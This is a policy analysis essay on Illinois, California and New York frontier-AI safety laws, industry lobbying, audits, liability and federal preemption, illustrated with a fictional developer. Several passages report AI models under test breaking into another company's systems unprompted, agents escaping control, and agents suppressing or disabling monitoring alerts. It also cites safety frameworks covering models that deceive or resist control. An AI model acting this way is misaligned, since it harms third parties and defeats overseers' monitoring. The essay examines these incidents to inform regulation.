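In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315, an Illinois bill that would make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires that. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it hadn't endorsed before Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI attributed its newest positions to a jump in what AI models can do. That explains the August request fairly well, but the company had already backed the Illinois bill, probably more because it planned to have large states pass matching laws that Congress could later adopt.

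### What Illinois copied and what it added

The Illinois act mostly repeats the other two laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using one "core regulatory template." Like California, Illinois requires large developers to describe how they "approach" ten topics, and it protects safety employees who report dangers. Like New York, it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. It also uses the other states' definition of an incident, so the fictional Larkspur still wouldn't have to report stolen model weights until someone died or was injured.

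The act bars local governments in Illinois from regulating frontier models, and it defers to federal law more than California's act does. California lets developers follow federal rules in place of its own only for incident reporting. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer can comply with the whole act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency agency has designated. The federal text must require equivalent or stricter audits and incident reports, and a developer that opts in and then breaks the federal rules violates the Illinois act. Developers therefore got part of what OpenAI had asked California for in 2025, but they can't comply with the act just by signing up to another set of rules.

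### What the auditors judge

The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section," the part of the act that covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and misleading statements. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether a framework is adequate, so the law firm Latham & Watkins calls these compliance audits.

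The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge of them have real power. The table shows how these rules apply to Larkspur, whose framework is weak but honest.

| Question about Larkspur | Must the auditor examine it? |
|---|---|
| Did two employees do the afternoon of testing that the framework promises? | Yes |
| Do the people responsible for the framework have enough authority to apply it? | Yes, as part of internal controls |
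| Has the company misled the public about the model's dangers? | Yes |
| Did it report critical safety incidents to the state? | Not directly, because another section contains that duty |
| Is an afternoon of testing enough? | No |
| Is the capability threshold absurdly high? | No |

The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor some way to assess the quality of the work. If Larkspur announces that its tests proved the model harmless, the auditor has to consider whether an afternoon's testing supports that claim. But if Larkspur only says that two people tested the model for an afternoon, it hasn't misled anyone.

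Larkspur chooses and pays its own auditor. The act forbids either to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and not copy them. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can face a fine for skipping the audit or breaking its framework, but not simply for ignoring the auditor's recommendations.

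These audits should still catch a company that does less than it promises, as the audits cut from SB 53 might have done.

### Who negotiated the bill and who opposed it

Illinois lawmakers held two long hearings on nearly four dozen AI bills and negotiated in private with industry. Moore (2026) reported in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that OpenAI and Anthropic both hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, and supported SB 315. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said that the bill and the laws in California and New York were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach."

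State Representative Daniel Didech had already included audits in Illinois HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which would also have required child protection plans for chatbots. Anthropic supported that stricter bill too. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored a Senate version of it before switching to SB 315, which she attributed to "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations. SB 315 left out the child protection plans but kept the audits, so neither company seems to have been determined to stop the audits.

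Trade associations opposed the audits required by Illinois SB 315. On June 2, Bos (2026), NetChoice's vice president of government affairs, urged Governor JB Pritzker to veto the bill or at least strike the audits in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST*. Bos argued companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards." Three days later, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) made the same complaint in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). The association wanted Illinois to first study whether qualified auditors existed and what standards they would apply, and cited Virginia and Connecticut as models.

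The associations were right that the profession is immature, but they exaggerated how much that matters for this law. An auditor with access and some technical staff needs no new science to find out whether Larkspur ran the tests it promised. The lack of standards is a bigger problem for assessing internal controls, since two competent auditors could disagree about how much power a safety committee needs. It would have been a very serious problem if Illinois had asked auditors to judge the frameworks themselves.

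Bos also warned of disproportionate harm to startups, but the revenue threshold exempts them from the audits. CCIA's proposal for a study was more reasonable, although Illinois had already allowed about 18 months between the signing and the first audits. Unlike a study, a firm requirement also gives people a reason to train as auditors.

The bill passed with broad bipartisan support, according to the Daily Herald, and Pritzker signed it on July 6. He said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Springfield Business Journal reported.

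In September, California began to build some of the missing infrastructure for audits. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The registry has to be ready by January 2029, a year after the Illinois audits begin. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing. Other associations had earlier objected to audits because no system existed for them. SB 53 still doesn't require an audit.

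### OpenAI's support for a liability shield

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had backed a very different Illinois bill. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February, according to PPC Land. The bill would have exempted a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" caused by its model if the developer hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had met other conditions. According to Fortune (2026), the bill covered death or serious injury to at least 100 people and property damage of more than $1 billion, even when the model had helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon.

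Suppose Larkspur's afternoon of testing misses a dangerous ability, and a terrorist then uses the model in an attack that kills 40 people. Their families could sue Larkspur for carelessness under ordinary law. If the attack killed 400 people, SB 3444 would have required the families to show that Larkspur was at least reckless, so a company that was only careless would have faced greater legal risk from the smaller attack.

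Anthropic opposed the bill. Its representative Cesar Fernandez told Fortune that transparency legislation shouldn't provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." This slightly exaggerated the bill's protection, because reckless companies would still have been liable, but it was consistent with the company's support for liability in the SB 1047 debate. A developer that took every reasonable precaution arguably deserves protection, but negligence law already provides much of it, since a plaintiff normally has to show that the developer was careless.

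By mid-May OpenAI was supporting SB 315, which leaves existing rights to damages in place. In September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane listed the state safety laws the company had supported, and SB 3444 wasn't among them.

### The request to extend SB 53

In July, models OpenAI was testing internally broke into another company's systems, and no state law required OpenAI to report it. On August 21 the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Lehane later wrote that OpenAI had advocated requiring developers to notify the affected organization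 promptly in writing.

Extending the law to unfinished models wouldn't have been enough by itself. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody had been hurt. OpenAI's proposal would have helped mainly by adding break-ins to the kinds of conduct the law covers. It still might not have covered a model that escaped its developer's control without accessing anyone else's confidential data.

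New York's original RAISE bill might well have covered the break-in, because it had a broad category for models that act without a user's request. Governor Hochul's rewrite removed that category, and Illinois adopted the narrower definition in the same month as the break-in.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and it apparently failed. On September 9, Lehane named four California bills that OpenAI supported and the Legislature had passed, and none would have amended SB 53. Two were the auditing bills, one dealt with children's use of chatbots, and one required synthetic DNA makers to follow federal screening standards.

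Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." But any update requires the Legislature to pass another bill. Scott Wiener thought Newsom had been wrong to veto SB 1047 and settle for the narrower SB 53.

### Reverse federalism

Lehane calls OpenAI's approach to the states "reverse federalism." In May he told Politico that the company wanted big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard," which Congress could then write into federal law. In July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) named the common elements as published safety frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" beyond these and thought states shouldn't conduct highly technical reviews or manage major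 national security risks.

Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's lobbying on SB 53, joked that this sounded "kinda like normal federalism." Gizmodo more harshly described the companies as trying to "work the refs" while the rules were still undecided.

Matching laws save companies work, and they let a state with few AI specialists borrow from one with more. But they also spread mistakes, and three states now have an incident definition that excludes most break-ins and thefts until someone is hurt. Still, Illinois was able to add audits to the common text, and OpenAI has since supported audits in a Massachusetts bill. By September Lehane was writing that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place", a noticeably looser position than he took in July.

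### The fight over preemption

A federal law that preempts state rules would stop states from making such additions. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Center for American Progress. In November President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, and in December he issued an executive order aimed at a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month.

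Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the bill would block states from regulating AI development for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that, in exchange, the bill would create federal requirements on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification.

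Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told Gizmodo that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." Her group also published polling in which 56% of Obernolte's constituents opposed his "efforts to weaken" California's laws on catastrophic risk. That wording assumes the bill would weaken those laws, so the poll is poor evidence of what voters think about preemption. Her point about a ceiling is stronger, because a three-year freeze would stop Illinois or California from, for example, closing the gap in the definition of an incident, no matter how many break-ins occurred.

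In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Peters praised its uniform standards as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork." The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill's mandatory frameworks and outside checks in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. It objected that the bill would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. If the bill also displaced state whistleblower protections, the Larkspur engineer who considers the company's threshold absurd could lose a protected way to report to the attorney general.

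On August 3, the law firm Steptoe's (2026) selective tracker of federal AI legislation listed only one enacted law, which covers sexual images published without consent. Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned but told the Guardian he expected a national law in early 2027.

OpenAI's June blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology analyzed, would make the common parts of the state laws federal law. By July the company wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to be able to evaluate the most advanced models, and it supported mandatory audits, incident reports, security standards and whistleblower protections. It wants these rules to apply only to the few well-funded companies at the frontier. Lehane doesn't explicitly ask Congress to override state laws in either of his essays, but in the July one he looks forward to "a single national frontier safety regime,"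 which would be hard to achieve if every state kept its own.

Lehane (2026) went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that frontier companies "largely set their own rules" and that democratically accountable standards should replace this arrangement. He wanted governments to set shared safety thresholds for when development has to slow down or stop. Under such a law, Larkspur could no longer choose its own threshold. But Lehane didn't propose where the thresholds should be, which is what companies are most likely to fight over.

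Anthropic would also prefer a single federal law, according to Moore, and has kept supporting state bills in the meantime.

### Which explanation fits best?

Lehane attributed OpenAI's September endorsements to new evidence of danger. He wrote that the company had not previously endorsed some of the four California bills and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities." OpenAI's conduct gives this explanation some support. According to The Next Web, it paused one kind of training on its upcoming models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, which puts a company at a disadvantage against its competitors. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested, more cynically, that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. OpenAI may welcome that publicity, but it would be an odd reason to delay its largest training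 run.

When OpenAI backed SB 315 in May, O'Leary gave its wish for a national standard as a reason. That explains its support much better than the danger that became public in July, which came too late to have influenced the decision. OpenAI's more obvious motive for supporting SB 3444 was to reduce its own legal exposure. Wanting a national standard doesn't explain that support, because California and New York had no liability shield for Illinois to match.

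Stricter laws might also give OpenAI an advantage over smaller rivals. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said the August proposals could create a "moat" around established companies, though he thought the protections might be needed anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). When OpenAI argued for lighter rules in 2025, it made a similar point, writing that large firms can absorb compliance costs and "early-stage teams often cannot."

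This explanation is weak for startups, since SB 53's main duties don't apply to them and OpenAI wants a federal law to exempt small developers too. It is stronger for large rivals that have spent less on safety. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," and a law would impose similar burdens on every frontier developer. That would help OpenAI compete, but it would also make it easier for any company to slow down. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily.

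Public pressure grew over the summer. On August 3, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models had entered, called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks. A month later, the lawmakers behind the three state laws asked AI companies for an independently verified agreement to pace development, according to Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026). Lehane's call for shared standards on when to slow down came five days later. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained in the Guardian that some of the companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

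Pressure and sincere alarm are hard to separate because the same incidents caused both. The timing of OpenAI's support helps somewhat, since it suggests how much the company risked each time. OpenAI backed SB 315 before the Illinois Senate had voted, when its support could still affect the outcome and trade associations were about to seek a veto. It endorsed the four California bills after the Legislature had passed them, on the same day that Newsom signed two of them. It asked for the SB 53 amendment when there was hardly any time to pass it. OpenAI could make the same request at the start of California's next session, when lawmakers would have months to consider it.

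## Is the case for adaptive rather than prescriptive rules sound?

The case for adaptive rules is a good argument against telling developers exactly how to test and safeguard their models, but a much weaker one for letting each company decide how safe is safe enough, which is mostly what the American state laws do. Anthropic made the case most fully in its August 2024 letter to Governor Newsom about SB 1047, where it also warned that disclosure would not be enough. That warning is still one of the best criticisms of the laws that followed.

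### The argument

Anthropic described a dilemma. AI was advancing fast enough to make regulation urgent, but so fast that nobody could be confident what the regulation should require. Its answer, with one premise that the letter leaves mostly implicit (the fourth), goes like this:

1. AI systems could make serious misuse possible soon, perhaps within one to three years, and the market won't deal well with catastrophic risks by itself.
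2. Ways of reducing those risks are still closer to research problems than to established practices.
3. Developers are better placed than most others to work out which practices prevent harm.
4. Rules that fix particular practices now would often fix the wrong ones, and burdensome or illogical rules would give safety regulation a bad name.
5. So the law should require a safety process without dictating what is in it, and should give companies strong reasons to make the process work.

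More prescriptive rules could come later, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years", once people knew better what worked.

Versions of this argument now come from outside the industry. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench bad policies if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait. Like Newsom's working group, the report favors laws that produce evidence to inform later ones.

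### Do the premises hold?

The first premise has held up fairly well, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed. Anthropic's letter was about people misusing models, but in the break-in OpenAI's models acted without anyone telling them to. Anthropic was roughly right about the capability but didn't foresee how the danger would appear. A statute listing the misuse tests of 2024 wouldn't have covered this case either, which is a point in favor of adaptive rules.

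But Anthropic's two forecasts imply that the danger could arrive a year before the rules. Serious misuse might become possible from August 2025, while prescriptive rules might make sense from August 2026 at the earliest. Anthropic could reply that a rule requiring the wrong test wouldn't protect anybody during that year, whereas a company's own process might. This is persuasive only if companies have a strong reason to run the process well.

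The second premise holds for some practices but not others. Measuring how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen is a research problem, but telling the state that a model's weights have been stolen is not. Schuett and colleagues similarly argue that the right level of detail varies between requirements, and that policymakers could already write some of them as rules. SB 53 contains a few prescriptive rules, such as the 15-day deadline for incident reports and the yearly review of each framework, and none of them requires settled science.

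A defender of adaptive rules could answer that basic precautions look obvious only after they fail. The law could have required companies to test hacking abilities in an isolated environment with no internet access, but OpenAI thought it was already doing that. A rule that set a result and left the method to the company might have worked better, such as a requirement to detect an escaped model within a day. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

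Debates over "adaptive" versus "prescriptive" rules tend to leave out some of the options. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, separates three kinds of rule. Technology-based rules tell a firm which equipment or methods to use, performance-based rules set a result, and management-based rules require the firm to plan. One of the paper's examples of the third kind is food safety law, which requires a processor to work out where contamination could enter its production line, set limits at those points, monitor them and keep records.

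Coglianese and Lazer concluded that planning rules can be effective where firms differ a lot from one another and where regulators find it hard to measure results. Frontier AI fits the second condition well, because nobody can precisely measure the probability of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. It fits the first less well, since there are only a handful of developers and they build fairly similar products. Coglianese and Lazer also found that planning rules involve the government at more stages than ordinary rules do, partly because people disagree about what good management is. The American rule for meat plants, adopted in 1996, combined compulsory plans with limits on salmonella, so inspectors could check results as well as paperwork. SB 53 requires a plan but sets no comparable limit on results.

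### Does knowing most justify deciding most?

Developers probably know more than anyone else about how their models fail, but they won't necessarily use this knowledge in the public's interest. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives conflict with that interest. They also assume that regulators are better at assessing whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. This seems right, since an official who couldn't design a test for dangerous biological capabilities could still see that two employees working for one afternoon aren't enough to carry one out.

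If that is right, the third premise supports letting the fictional Larkspur write its own framework, but not leaving that framework unreviewed. Schuett and colleagues recommend that the law start with binding principles, that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and that governments urgently build expertise. The law would then become more rule-based over time. California, New York and Illinois gave companies the discretion this proposal would allow, but didn't adopt a binding principle that a model must be reasonably safe.

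Anthropic's best reply is that inexperienced officials may reward whatever paperwork looks familiar. In 2024 this was a fair worry about a California office that didn't exist yet. Experts are also scarce, and companies compete for them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group and co-wrote its report, *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic, while another co-author now works at the state office that receives incident reports. But the state can address these problems by hiring people before starting reviews, or by beginning with the most glaring cases, without the law permanently ruling out judgments about quality.

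Knowing more than its regulator also makes a company harder to supervise. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but later admitted more than 80 to investigators. The attorney general also complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with a "smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted documents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, and no court has tested the allegations. Still, if a law relies on what companies know, the state needs a dependable way to find it out.

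### Who gets to adapt?

The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from the framework-based laws. All three states wrote into statute a definition of "critical safety incident" that, in the view of California's emergency officials, did not cover the July break-in. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the definition works badly even in the one category that doesn't require actual harm. In that category, the model's deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk, which a developer often can't establish before an investigation. Requiring that information before a report makes little sense, because the report is supposed to produce it.

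Fixed rules can entrench mistakes, but Larkspur could not fix this one by revising its framework, however often it did so. Arnold and Llerena propose giving a regulator limited power to update developers' reporting requirements as people learn more.

"Adaptive" can therefore describe either a company's power to rewrite its own commitments or a public body's power to change what the law requires of every company. The table shows which of these powers each law allows, with the EU for comparison.

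| Law | Can a company rewrite its framework? | Can a public body change the duties without new legislation? | Can the state punish an inadequate but honest framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, with published reasons | No, apart from recognizing federal incident-reporting rules | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes, with published reasons | Partly, mainly on reporting and publication | No |
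| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes | Mainly by recognizing federal rules as an alternative | No |
| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Yes, but it must still manage the risks adequately | Partly, because "state of the art" is a moving standard | Yes |

SB 53 lets Larkspur adapt quickly but gives the state almost no power to do the same. Larkspur can adopt a better test as soon as it invents one, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend "appropriate updates to the law" (McGuireWoods, 2025) when it learns of one.

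The examples in Anthropic's 2024 letter don't make clear which kind of rule the company wanted. They included third-party auditors, incentives that don't prescribe behavior, and mandatory processes with flexible contents. A year later, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it did ask for regulators to be able to update the rules. The Assembly had just removed that power from the bill.

Regulators given this power could use it to pursue unrelated goals, as Anthropic feared in 2024, or come under the influence of the companies they supervise. But a legislature can limit an agency to named subjects, as New York did. Withholding the power also makes mistakes harder to fix, because states copy one another's laws, and each state that copied a faulty definition would have to amend its own statute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging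 consensus on published safety frameworks.

### The missing half of the argument

Anthropic said a frontier AI law needs transparency, incentives to make safety plans effective, and as little collateral damage as possible. It said transparency alone would not be enough, because companies could declare "very weak" practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". Larkspur is in almost exactly that position under SB 53.

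Anthropic's letter suggested several stronger incentives, including greater liability for catastrophes, insurance, and a system of private regulators with a reason to prevent catastrophes. It linked to a 2023 paper on private regulators by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. In their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators. Each company must hire one, and the government can revoke a regulator's license if it fails to achieve those outcomes.

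An example with invented numbers shows why the choice matters. Suppose a proper test would cost Larkspur $5 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The test would be worth about $10 million to society, so Larkspur ought to run it.

- Under SB 53, if Larkspur promises the test and skips it, with an even chance of getting caught, it faces an expected fine of at most $500,000 for a single violation. If it never promises the test, the expected fine is zero.
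- Under a liability rule, Larkspur would count only the damages it could actually pay. If it would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion, the test saves it about $2 million, which is still less than the test costs.
- If the law made Larkspur insure against the whole $10 billion, and the insurer could price the risk accurately, running the test would cut its premium by about $10 million. Larkspur would then run it.

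The third case depends on a very optimistic assumption about insurers, who have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base their prices. Reputation also matters in all three cases, since a scandal could cost a large developer far more than $5 million. But the example suggests that even liability, the incentive Anthropic pushed hardest for in 2024, might have been too weak on its own to prevent the worst disasters.

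None of the enacted American laws contains the kind of harder incentive Anthropic described. European law comes closest, with fines for failing to manage risks adequately. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that liability provisions were traded away in SB 53 and that technology industry lobbying had weakened it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 anyway, and liability wasn't among the improvements it asked for.

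A defender of SB 53 can say that disclosure was meant only as a first step. Brookings describes the thinking behind the act as a belief that transparency can create the "information infrastructure" for future AI policy. That would be a good defense if the information were reliable, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance. It also quotes Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough."

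The public hasn't seen much of this evidence yet either. The state's yearly reports don't begin until 2027. One will cover whistleblowers, as ZwillGen notes, and another will cover incidents, using a definition that excluded the best-known incident of 2026.

### How have companies used the freedom to revise?

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before the act took effect. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further than the law. This is a sensible way to keep legal duties clear, but it means California can't necessarily enforce a promise made in the better-known policy.

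The leading developers had been revising their voluntary frameworks since well before then. The table gives some of the main changes.

| Revision | Commitments loosened | Commitments strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | More detail on security and on models that deceive their developers |
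| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion no longer tracked as a severe risk; requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | New research categories, including models that hide their abilities |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard for its next safety level no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None of comparable importance |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None of comparable importance | New threshold for harmful manipulation; more on models that resist human control |
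| Anthropic, February 2026 | No longer promises to pause by itself whenever its safeguards aren't ready | Regular risk reports, a published safety roadmap, and outside review in some cases |

Some of these changes fit the case for adaptive rules. In 2023 few people were writing corporate policies about models that resist shutdown, and Google DeepMind could add the subject to its own policy without waiting for a legislature. OpenAI's choice to stop treating persuasion as a severe risk is debatable, but a reasonable company could have made it after learning more.

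Other changes had less to do with learning. All three companies made some of their commitments depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic explained its 2026 change by saying that it wouldn't help anyone if one careful developer stopped while others raced ahead. That may well be true, but it is also a strong argument for a common minimum that no company can rewrite, since each would find it easier to keep a burdensome commitment if its rivals had to keep it too.

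Only the last revision in the table was made while SB 53 was in force. If a company weakens the framework it publishes under the act, the public should at least find out, but the state can't reject the company's reasons.

Self-written frameworks can still constrain the companies that write them. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. OpenAI also said it had paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. Its framework calls for safeguards during development at that level. The pause came soon after a very public embarrassment, so it is hard to know whether the framework alone would have led to it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules because of the July incident and the months of smaller breakouts before it.

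### Alleged breaches and enforcement

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it, the first prominent allegation of its kind against a developer. OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's own framework requires special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do, and the group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

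OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act independently for long periods, and that it had clarified this in the safety report released with the model. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

It isn't obvious who was right. This is a weakness in the law, because a company can write an unclear rule for itself and then explain what it meant on the day it releases the product. In contract disputes, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. A California court might do the same with a safety framework, but SB 53 doesn't require it to. If the state had written the standard, OpenAI could still have disputed its meaning, but it couldn't have settled the dispute by clarifying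 its own intentions.

California's biggest enforcement action so far relies mainly on older laws. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack. The title page of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. The unfair competition law also lets plaintiffs rely on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 may still play a part in the case. California doesn't appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53.

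The older laws have some advantages for the state. A court can order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. The attorney general also does not have to connect the case to a catastrophic risk. But the older laws provide for only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53.

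Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri's objection that the suit singles out one company for a problem "identified by every major AI lab." Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack. The objection deserves some weight, because other companies may disclose less if the state punishes the one that discloses most. It is less convincing as a defense of OpenAI's own precautions.

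Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had filed a broader suit. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, and LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to halt further development. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, so private groups have to sue under another law.

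These cases complicate the argument for adaptive rules. Bonta summarized existing law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That is a broad principle, much like those Schuett and colleagues wanted to start with, but they also wanted a regulator that would build expertise. Here a judge will have to decide what "proper" means, probably after hearing experts disagree. If developers worried in 2024 that an inexperienced state office would judge their precautions badly, they should worry at least as much about a judge doing so.

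### Has the time for prescriptive rules come?

Anthropic wrote that prescriptive rules could make sense in two to three years, once best practices were better established. The two-year mark came in August 2026, but the state of those practices matters more than the date.

Best practices for AI safety have become clearer in some areas. Most published frameworks share a set of basic elements, Europe expects outside evaluation, and in September OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked governments to set shared thresholds for slowing or stopping development. A legislature could now require developers to report stolen weights and escaped models, or to have outsiders test their most capable models, without committing to a particular theory of AI safety.

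Methods for monitoring AI are less settled than they looked in 2024. According to Boone's description of Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A law that had prescribed the monitoring methods of 2024 might now be making people feel safer than they are.

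Safety practices may never settle, which is a problem for Anthropic's timetable. Methods that work on one generation of models can fail on the next, and a developer that prefers flexibility can always truthfully point to research that still needs doing. Anthropic didn't propose a test for when practices are mature enough, or say who should apply it. A law could do both, for example by requiring a regulator to decide every two years which voluntary practices should become compulsory, and to give reasons for each one it leaves out. That would be close to what Schuett and colleagues have in mind, though it would need a regulator with much more power than California's Department of Technology.

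Anthropic gave aerospace and cars as examples of mature industries where prescriptive rules often work. Those industries learned many of their rules from accidents that were terrible but limited enough for investigators to study and society to survive. Frontier AI laws are meant to prevent disasters too severe to accept as a source of lessons. Most of the evidence will therefore have to come from near misses, but the three state laws don't require developers to report most of them.

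## How much of the final texts was the companies' doing?

Companies and their trade associations probably caused most of the cuts that California's Assembly made to SB 53 in 2025, including the loss of the audits. Indirectly, they probably also caused much of what New York cut from the RAISE Act. They contributed less directly to the basic idea of a disclosure law, since Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his working group's advice had already made such a law likely. Even Anthropic, whose 2024 requests most resemble the laws that followed, failed to get the liability rule it had called the core of its proposal.

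### Why influence is hard to prove

A company can get what it wanted because other people wanted it too. Suppose a fictional company, Larkspur, writes to a senator asking for a 15-day deadline on incident reports, and the senator's bill includes one. The letter may have persuaded the senator, or the senator may have chosen 15 days before reading it. Larkspur could also have had a lot of influence that nobody can see, for instance if the senator never proposed audits because Larkspur's lobbyist had said the company would fight them.

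The easiest way to judge the companies' influence is to compare what they asked for with what the final law says. This shows whether the law suits a company but not why, though dates can sometimes help explain that. The July 2025 text of SB 53 already had the 15-day deadline and no duty of reasonable care, so the Assembly's later amendments can't explain either one. The audit requirement was in the July text but was removed by September 5.

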